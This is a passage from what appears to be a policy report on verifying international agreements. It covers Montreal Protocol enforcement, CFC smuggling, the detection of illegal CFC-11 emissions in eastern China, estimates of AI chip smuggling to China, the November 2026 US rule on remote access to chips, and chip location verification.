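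Researchers could try to separate these causes by comparing when different countries joined:

| Main cause | What the record should show | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trade bans | Countries that export refrigerators or electronics join before similar countries that do not | South Korea joined despite high costs |
| Payments | Countries eligible for the Fund join soon after its creation, and others do not change their behaviour | Developing countries joined quickly after 1990 |
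| Cheap substitutes | Countries cut their use of CFCs whether or not they have joined or their deadline has arrived | By 1995, 46 of 60 developing countries with approved plans had promised to finish early |

None of this evidence is decisive. The London meeting that created the Fund also agreed to widen the export ban and speed up the phase-out, so any of the three could have caused a rush of new members after 1990. Export markets could also explain why some countries finished the phase-out early. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, but firms that had stopped using CFCs increased their exports, which helped persuade the government to bring its own deadline forward by five years.

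The OECD thinks it is impossible to measure how much each factor contributed, but it suggests a plausible sequence. The Fund brought in China and India, and the market left to non-parties was then so small that nearly all of them were better off joining. This resembles the participation threshold in the 100-state example, except that members paid to bring in the countries that pushed participation past the threshold. Rich countries had joined earlier without payments, so the low cost and the danger to their own people probably mattered more to them.

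A 2016 amendment may provide better evidence of the trade ban's effect. Members agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products and do not harm ozone but warm the climate. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* counts 50 members that had not ratified the amendment and notes that it makes the rules on non-members relevant again. If many of these members ratify just before the HFC trade ban takes effect, and the payments on offer have not changed, the ban is more likely than the payments to be the cause.

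### The black market in CFCs

Much of the smuggling in the 1990s took place between members, because the treaty gave them different deadlines. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, dates the first wave to 1995 and 1996, when the European Union and the United States stopped most CFC production. Factories in India, Mexico and China could legally continue producing CFCs. Millions of older American cars still had air conditioners that needed them. The Minnesota Daily reported that a pound cost less than $2 in India or Mexico but $13 to $20 on the American black market.

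Smugglers hid their goods among legal shipments. According to Inter Press Service, some declared that cylinders arriving in Miami would go by rail to New York for export, but sent them to local warehouses. Others labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty did not limit recycled ones. Small buyers could cross the border themselves. Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market* quotes an American customs official on a taco stand in Tijuana, Mexico, that sold one-pound cans of CFCs.

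In January 1997 the US attorney general, Janet Reno, said that federal agencies had seized 1.5 million pounds (680 tonnes) of Freon since 1994, worth up to $18 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. Officials estimated that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds (about 9,000 tonnes) in the previous year. Three years of seizures came to less than 8 per cent of one year's estimated smuggling.

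Punishments may have been too light to deter large buyers. ACHR News reported that one American company agreed to pay a $1 million fine after prosecutors charged it with receiving about 18,000 smuggled 30-pound cylinders. At the black-market prices above, the contents would have been worth $7 million to $11 million. Process Engineering's *CFC smuggling ring broken by EU* (2000) reported that investigators in Europe broke up a ring that had imported more than 1,000 tonnes of Chinese CFCs under false labels, but they seized only 150 tonnes.

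The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes a year for illegal trade worldwide. Such figures are rough because officials have to guess how much they missed. But the estimate for the United States is only about 2.5 per cent of the 364,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons that the country used in 1986, so smuggling offset only a small part of the American cuts. To let governments compare their records, members agreed in 1997 to require licences for all imports and exports of the chemicals, but they rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system.

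A hardware treaty that gave poorer members extra time would similarly let some members legally make uncertified devices while others banned them. The OECD thinks that more money from rich countries would have allowed developing countries to phase out CFCs sooner, leaving less opportunity for smuggling. Paying for poorer members to certify their devices early might likewise leave less opportunity to smuggle uncertified ones.

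### How far hardware resembles CFCs

A small number of companies make advanced AI chips and sell them across borders, as with CFCs, so an entry clause based on market share could work for chips too. If members refused to import uncertified robots or drones, countries that export them would also have a reason to join, as South Korea had with the Montreal Protocol.

The resemblance is weaker in what a state gives up by joining. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, so once substitutes were cheap, hardly anybody had a reason to prefer the old chemicals. But a certified chip, however cheap, would block computations a state might want to run. The comparison is closer for DNA synthesisers, because a synthesiser with a checker could still make nearly everything an ordinary laboratory needs.

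AI chips can also give a state a military advantage, which CFCs did not. China and India wanted refrigeration, and the Fund could pay the extra cost of providing it without CFCs. A similar fund could pay for checkers and inspectors, but it probably couldn't compensate a state for losing its lead over a rival.

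## The CFC-11 emissions found in the atmosphere

The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop making CFCs by 2010, and every country had joined by then. Within a few years, factories were secretly making CFC-11. CIRES, an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado, calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty. Scientists discovered the production by measuring CFC-11 in the air, after governments had reported almost no production for years.

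CFC-11 forms the bubbles in some insulating foams. Much of it stays in the foam and leaks out over decades, so scientists expected some emissions to continue after production stopped. They call the amount held in existing products the bank, and estimated it at 1.42 million tonnes in 2008. To detect new production, they had to show that emissions were too large to have come from the bank alone.

### Calculating emissions from concentrations

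Natural processes high in the atmosphere slowly destroy CFC-11, and new emissions replace part of the loss. If the concentration falls more slowly than natural loss alone would make it fall, emissions must account for the difference:

emissions = natural loss − observed fall

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air samples that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration collects about once a week at 12 remote sites. A simplified version of their calculation for 2002 to 2012 has four steps:

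1. The concentration averaged about 247 parts per trillion and fell by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year.
2. If CFC-11 has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, the natural loss was 247 ÷ 57.5, or 4.3 parts per trillion a year.
3. Emissions therefore replaced 4.3 − 2.1 = 2.2 parts per trillion a year.
4. One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so emissions were about 53,000 tonnes a year.

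Between mid-2015 and mid-2017, the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 was about 230 parts per trillion and fell by only 1.0 ± 0.2 parts per trillion a year. Natural processes removed 4.0 parts per trillion a year, which implies that emissions added 3.0 parts per trillion, or 72,000 tonnes, a year.

The lifetime of CFC-11 is the least certain number. The best estimate is 52 years, but it could be from 43 to 67. The table repeats the simplified calculation for both extremes, with results in thousands of tonnes a year.

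| Assumed lifetime | Emissions, 2002–2012 | Emissions, mid-2015 to mid-2017 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 years | 87 | 104 | 17 |
| 57.5 years | 53 | 72 | 19 |
| 67 years | 38 | 58 | 20 |

The estimate of total CFC-11 emissions can more than double depending on the atmospheric lifetime assumed for the gas, but the estimated rise hardly changes. Scientists could therefore be much more certain that emissions had increased than of how large they were.

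Montzka and colleagues' own model treats the two hemispheres and the upper atmosphere separately. It gives average emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014 to 2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13 per cent. The error ranges are one standard deviation, so each has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. The simplified calculation gives a larger rise, probably because it covers slightly different years and ignores the time the gas takes to mix into the upper atmosphere.

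### Ruling out other explanations

A change in air circulation could also have slowed the fall, by carrying less CFC-11 up to where it breaks down. But most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the gas takes about a year to mix into the Southern. Extra emissions should therefore widen the gap in concentration between the hemispheres, and after 2012 the gap grew by 50 per cent. In computer simulations that held emissions constant, it did not grow. But the simulations also suggested that circulation caused part of the slowdown, so the true rise in emissions might have been as little as half the estimate.

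Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it. They thought old foam was unlikely to be leaking fast enough to explain the measurements, because the share of the bank that escapes each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolishing insulated buildings could make foam leak faster, but that should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

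Measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. After 2012, the observatory's autumn readings of CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with those of other industrial chemicals that the region emits in large quantities.

### Tracing the source to eastern China

By the time air reaches a remote site, it has mixed too thoroughly to show which province emissions came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) therefore relied on two stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that the spikes grew after 2012. In an article for Dialogue Earth, the researchers explain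 that they then used weather data to simulate where each plume had come from.

They found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to this region. The share is uncertain partly because the size of the global rise is uncertain. Dividing 7,000 tonnes by Montzka and colleagues' central estimate of the global rise gives 54 per cent, but the error range of that estimate alone allows a share of 39 to 88 per cent.

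Nobody has located the source of the rest. The network had stations in eastern Asia, Europe, North America and Australia, but it could not trace emissions from large parts of Africa, South America and southern and central Asia to a region. Even for China, the two stations gave reliable results only for the east, where about 35 per cent of the population lives. A factory outside the areas covered would still have added to the global total, but scientists could not have told where it was.

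### Factory inquiries and China's response

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), the campaign group that had tracked CFC smuggling in the 1990s, looked for who was using the gas. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presents evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. Executives said this was common in the industry. EIA calculated that use on the scale they described could explain most of the emissions. Laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated.

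EIA thought the motive was mainly economic and that penalties had been too weak. Cheap substitutes had made it easy for most users to give up CFCs, but evidently not for all. The foam makers were also in a member state, so a ban on trade with non-members could not have deterred them.

China's first inspections found much less than EIA had. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* quotes a letter from the Chinese embassy in London, which said that officials had checked 19 foam companies, detected CFC-11 at one, found none at 12 and were still investigating six. They also discovered two illegal producers, and the police brought charges. By November 2018 the government had begun what EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2018) calls an unprecedented nationwide enforcement action.

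HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings about eastern China but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties. Inspectors eventually found three illegal production sites, all fairly small. EIA points out that three small plants could not have produced the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes that the treaty's technical experts had estimated were being made illegally each year.

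The charges and closures suggest that China's government enforced the rules poorly rather than deliberately breaking them. But inspectors found too little CFC-11 to account for the emissions measured in the atmosphere, so most of the producers may have stopped before anyone identified them. This makes little difference to the ozone layer, provided they do not start again.

### The fall in emissions

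Emissions fell soon after the discovery. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that emissions dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes in 2019. The 2019 total is close to the average for 2008 to 2012. The gap between the hemispheres narrowed again, and the autumn pattern at Mauna Loa disappeared.

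CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year lower in 2019 than in 2014 to 2017. This drop accounts for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall over the same period, so other regions probably contributed too. Measurements at Gosan and Hateruma also showed that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, were higher than expected after 2013 and fell a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did. This supports the view that factories there had been making CFC-11 as well as using it.

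Montzka and colleagues think the fall probably resulted from enforcement in China and elsewhere. It began before the Covid-19 pandemic, so the pandemic does not explain it. But the timing does not show how much of the fall was due to inspections and how much to publicity, since producers who read that scientists could detect their emissions had a reason to stop before an inspector arrived.

The damage will continue because foam makers sealed much of the new CFC-11 into their products. The industry estimates that 4 to 10 per cent of the gas escapes during production and another 17 to 50 per cent while workers make the foam. From these losses and the excess emissions, Montzka and colleagues infer unreported production of 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. The bank, meaning the CFC-11 still held in products, grew by between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes. However, the treaty's scientific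 panel concluded that the episode was unlikely to have a statistically significant effect on the recovery of the ozone layer, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

### Changes to monitoring since 2018

EIA's *Chemical Nightmare* (2022) notes that the treaty's monitoring and compliance system had missed the illegal production for years. That system depends largely on what governments report. In 2018, the treaty's members asked their scientific panel to report on the emissions (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXX/3*). A year later, they reminded one another that import and export licences must also cover controlled chemicals intended for permitted uses, such as raw material for other products. They also asked their technical experts how the supply of CFC-11's ingredients related to the emissions.

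Filling the gaps in the station network has taken longer. Members adopted decisions on atmospheric monitoring in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023. At the members' 2025 meeting, seven years after the discovery, the Ozone Secretariat was still reporting on work to evaluate possible sites and refine cost estimates.

CFC-11 emissions have shown no sign of a second surge. The Ozone Secretariat says that they have fallen substantially below their 2008 to 2012 level. But a briefing by EIA (2023) lists estimates showing that five less common CFCs were still being emitted in 2020. Some of these gases can escape while companies make permitted chemicals, so they don't necessarily come from secret factories. A similar dispute now concerns HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. According to IISD, differences between reported and measured HFC emissions were among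 the more contentious subjects of the 2025 meeting. The treaty's technical experts devoted a volume of their September 2026 report to HFC-23.

### What signal would an uncertified device give off?

Neither universal membership nor reporting prevented the violation. Scientists detected it because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for decades. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year raises the concentration by about half a part per trillion. Scientists might mistake one year's increase for an effect of the weather, but the excess accumulates for as long as the cheating continues. The measurements also included every source, however small, and did not require China's permission. Even so, scientists did not publish evidence of the rise in emissions until May 2018, more than five years after it began.

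An uncertified chip releases nothing that could be detected in the way CFC-11 was. Power records and satellite images can help to find a large data centre, but somebody would still have to examine its chips, because the centre uses electricity and gives off heat whether or not they contain a checker. A data centre also becomes much harder to find if it is divided into smaller sites, whereas atmospheric measurements would still detect CFC-11 if a hundred workshops shared the production.

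Checking chip sales records is the closest equivalent to measuring CFC-11 in the air. Inspectors could use the records to look for chips that factories had made but nobody had declared or scrapped, much as reviewers compared diamond exports with production. As with diamonds, a dishonest government could falsify the figures, a risk that did not apply to the concentration of CFC-11 in the air over South Korea.

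Both methods have trouble detecting stockpiles. CFC-11 sealed in foam is not in the air, which is why estimates of illegal production vary by a factor of four. Chips in a warehouse use no electricity, so neither power records nor signs of cooling would reveal them.

Small devices are even harder to detect. A DNA synthesiser or a drone uses too little power to stand out, and the first sign of a dangerous one might be the harm it causes. Sales of the chemicals that synthesisers use might provide some evidence, though legitimate laboratories buy them too.

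EIA's inquiries would be easier to copy than the atmospheric measurements. Its investigators talked to companies and had their products tested. This should also work for uncertified devices on open sale, because customers have to be able to find the sellers. It would work much less well against a government that built chips for its own use. EIA also started after scientists had shown that a large source existed and roughly how big it was. Investigators looking for uncertified hardware might have no such estimate with which to judge whether they had found most of it.

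## Counting and locating AI chips that evade export controls

Researchers have rough estimates of evasion for one kind of hardware, the advanced AI chips that the United States refuses to sell to China. The US Commerce Department first restricted these exports in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls are the closest current test of how chips might evade a certified-hardware regime, because they cover the same chips and many of the same buyers. However, export controls aim to keep chips out of China, so they fail as soon as a chip arrives, whereas a smuggled certified chip would still contain its checker until somebody disabled it.

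### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that police and journalists have found. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, did this for 2024. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud-computing company in a third country, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. The median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Depending on the true figure, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the AI-training computing power that China acquired that year.

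The CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. It counts them in H100-equivalents, which adjust for speed: a newer B200 counts as more than two H100s, and an older A100 as about a third of one. Epoch made two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and one from evidence of chips on sale in China. A simplified version of the first has four steps:

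1. The publicly alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch counts between half and all of the chips in the largest case, and between none and all in the second largest. The middle of each range leaves a total of about 191,000.
3. Epoch assumes that about 80 per cent of what is alleged is accurate, which leaves 153,000.
4. It also assumes that about 25 per cent of all diversion has come to light, so the true total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000.

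Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The result depends mostly on the detection rate, which Epoch thinks could be from 10 to 80 per cent. In the simplified version, a 10 per cent rate gives a total of 1.5 million and an 80 per cent rate gives 190,000. The central figure of 25 per cent comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is an analogy and not a measurement of chip smuggling.

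For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for companies that smuggle chips for their own use.

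| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, from known cases | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

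The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a similar total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. But these estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed the CNAS assumptions about sellers. If CNAS was wrong about the size of the Chinese market, the later estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares import and export records for the same trade, as investigators did with diamonds. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in two of the alleged cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia alone would then account for a substantial part of Epoch's total, although customs figures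 can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as countries classifying goods differently.

In the most recent estimate, the Institute for Progress attributes 22 per cent of China's AI computing power to smuggled Nvidia chips and another 24 per cent to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The Russian technology site ServerNews gives the institute's total for China as 4.6 million H100-equivalents, so the smuggled share would be about 1 million.

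Epoch estimated a higher smuggled share, about a third, but left rented chips out of its total. Leaving them out of the institute's total too would raise its figure to 22 ÷ 76, or 29 per cent, so the two estimates of the share are much closer than they seem.

### Charges, a plea deal and an investigation

Courts have so far confirmed only a small part of the alleged smuggling. The cases on Epoch's list range from a college student with six chips to schemes worth billions of dollars, and the two largest account for almost 90 per cent of the total.

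In the largest case, the US Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. The charges, which have not been proven in court, allege that the buyer was a front company that sent the servers on to China through a network of brokers. By Epoch AI's reading, the indictment claims that most of the servers went to China but explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived there, in April and May 2025.

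The second case has not led to charges. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch quotes. Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites showed the equivalent of only about 86,000. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 are, so Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. US officials have confirmed a criminal investigation, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Megaspeed says it obeys export laws and will cooperate, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

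The firmest case accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total on Epoch's list. According to a plea deal in the prosecution of Hao Global, a company accused of diverting H100s, 1,776 of the chips are believed to have reached China. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. Transformer cites reports that the chips were on their way to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, but the fraud charge alone does not show where they went.

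Shipping and purchasing records also document only small amounts. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped several routes by which restricted chips reach China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* gives some of the figures. Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million in about six months, mostly as part of larger equipment contracts. Another $13.4 million worth travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, so it would have missed mislabelled ones. According to CNAS, smugglers have described chips as tea or toys.

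Nvidia told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and the press was insignificant beside the computing capacity China already had, Infobae reports. That claim is easiest to defend if we count only chips that someone has specifically alleged reached China. This means including $510 million of the Supermicro servers and none of Megaspeed's missing chips, which cuts Epoch's list from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 60,000. The shorter list is just over 1 per cent of the Institute for Progress's total for China, and the full list is about 6 per cent. But Nvidia's claim covers only diversion that has been found. If most smuggling goes undetected, as Epoch and CNAS both think, the true share could be 20 per cent or more.

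Investigators may have found little because there are so few of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls, while CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases alone. In August 2025 the Atlantic Council, a think tank that supports stronger tracking, wrote that a single American export-control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. Regulators enforcing hardware safety rules on a similar budget would probably know just as little about how many chips evade those rules.

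The amount of smuggling also depends on what people can buy legally. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China between then and July. Smuggling might also jump whenever a certified-hardware regime tightened a rule, because older, less restricted devices would become more valuable.

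### Using a chip without importing it

A Chinese company can use restricted chips over the internet by renting capacity in a foreign data centre. The chips stay in the country that Nvidia was allowed to sell them to. In *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (The Korea Times, 2026), the investor Stephen Wu gives the example of chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that comply fully with American law "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

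Until November 2026, American rules prevented a Chinese company from freely buying advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but allowed it to rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a licence requirement dating from 2023 applies to advanced chips sent to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. BIS had advised that supplying computing power was not an export, because the supplier sent the user no goods, software or technology.

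The United States may have left this gap open on purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests three possible reasons: renting let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, earned money for American cloud providers, and gave Washington something to withdraw later.

Estimates of rented computing power are even less certain than those of smuggling. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and attributed more than a third of the total to renting. By November, ChinaTalk had built a new model and lowered that share to about a fifth. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were commercially available for rent worldwide, but only some of the customers are Chinese, so this total does not show how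 much China rents.

Rented chips matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they tend to be in larger clusters than chips made in China. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Three sites in Johor have 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants.

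Renting would be less of a problem for a rule built into the chip than for the American controls, which depend on who the user is. A chip cannot identify its user, but a certified chip in Johor would run the same check on a program from Shenzhen as on one from Kuala Lumpur.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on data centres extended American export controls from companies that buy chips to companies that rent access to them. A data centre needs a licence once it gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined computing power. ChinaTalk converts this to about 760 H100s. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would take about 15 days to do the amount of training that their draft treaty bans, so restricted companies could still do that much training while staying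 just below the limit.

Data centres that share computing work count as one, so an owner cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among several buildings. The rule also covers a data centre that trains models for the restricted companies instead of renting chips to them, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Existing providers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

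A second part of the rule targets smuggling. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. The department also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. These measures resemble the trade penalties in the theory of treaties, except that one state would impose them without an agreement.

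The rule has several gaps:

- **Recommendation systems:** no licence is necessary for computing power used only to rank or suggest content, as on shopping sites and social media. ChinaTalk points out that the owner of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, whose business includes such systems. Officials would have to tell that work apart from training a chatbot.
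- **Data centres in the United States:** ChinaTalk reads the rule as leaving out a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, though it expects the government to clarify this. Carnegie had noted earlier that BIS has little power over such sites, because supplying chips to an American data centre is not an export.
- **Hidden customers:** a tenant can rent through an intermediary. CBS News and C4ADS found that a Chinese-owned partner of Nvidia had agreed to lease 300 servers with advanced chips to what CBS described as a small whisky importer in Taiwan, Korea JoongAng Daily reports.

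The rule might also face a challenge in court. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that BIS thought it lacked that power under existing law. Nvidia says it supports legislation to give BIS the power.

Companies reacted within two weeks, according to press reports listed by Korea JoongAng Daily. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gave up a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia. Its competitor Zhipu AI had planned to release a new model in November, but the restrictions could delay it until 2027. Some distributors said they would not sell chips to anyone who rented computing power to Chinese companies, even amounts below the legal limit. The distributors' response suggests that a rule can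 stop more activity than it prohibits if suppliers fear losing access to the chips.

These early reactions do not show how much computing power China will lose. ChinaTalk estimates, using a model, that by the end of 2028 each 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's supply of computing power for advanced AI by a little more than a month. Stopping half of the rented computing power would delay it by more than five months. ChinaTalk is uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. It also leaves open how Chinese developers will try to make up the loss, for example by renting chips in the United States or trying more often to steal the weights of American models.

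### How location verification works

Checks on tenants do not help when someone has moved a chip. Location verification tests whether a chip is still near where it should be. As Transformer describes it, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity, using a private key inside the chip as in the device identity check described earlier. The server measures how long the reply takes.

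A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. It has to go to the chip and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It could be in Johor, just across the strait, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The calculated distance is an upper limit, and the chip may be much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and equipment along the way adds delay. A slow reply by itself therefore doesn't show whether the chip is near or far. The method doesn't give an exact address or require access to the chip's data.

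The method would cost little compared with the value of the smuggled chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, estimates that the method would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The software update might cost less than $1 million. One reported order of smuggled H100s was worth $120 million. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

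Location verification has three main limits. A chip that never connects to the internet sends no reply. A missing reply does not show what has happened, since the chip may be broken, switched off or in storage. Even a chip that is clearly in the wrong country keeps working, because the method only measures where it is.

In a hypothetical example, a company exports 1 million chips and smugglers divert 3 per cent of them, all of which stop replying. Of the rest, 5 per cent fail to reply for innocent reasons. Inspectors would have to investigate 30,000 diverted chips and 48,500 innocent ones, so most of the alarms would be false. But they would have 78,500 chips to look for instead of 1 million, and they would know who had bought each one. The replies would also provide the first systematic data on how many chips go missing, a figure that Epoch and CNAS had to guess.

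Location checks do not detect remote access. A chip in Johor rented by someone in Shenzhen would pass every check. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that location alone does not show how somebody uses a chip, and it wants the US government to check data centres' customers as well.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to track the chips' locations and tell BIS if one turned up outside its authorised destination. According to Infobae, exporters could comply through inspections, sworn statements or a system in which the chip reports its position. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that having chips report their position was the cheapest of these options.

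The chip industry opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a study of whether they were technically feasible. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Nvidia worried that foreign customers would stop trusting its chips. The Chinese government had already raised questions about the chips' security, and buyers elsewhere might turn to a supplier whose chips had no tracking.

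The technical objection may be weaker than the commercial one. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm his account. It already had a suitable product, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025. The product lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can show which country each chip is in.

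On 30 November 2026, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI to use this tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool will record which chips a company has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, compared with roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in Epoch's worldwide count. Nvidia also decides which customers must use it, although it earns money from selling to them. A law would apply to every exporter and not depend on the company's willingness to lose sales.

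Supporters tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets US defence policy. The Senate's version also contained two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the White House added provisions to it on Chinese access to data centres abroad. The Match Act would require American allies to stop selling chip-making equipment to China, a restriction that under CoCom would have needed every member's consent. In early December, while Congress was still considering the measures, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of them passing was as high as 65 per cent.

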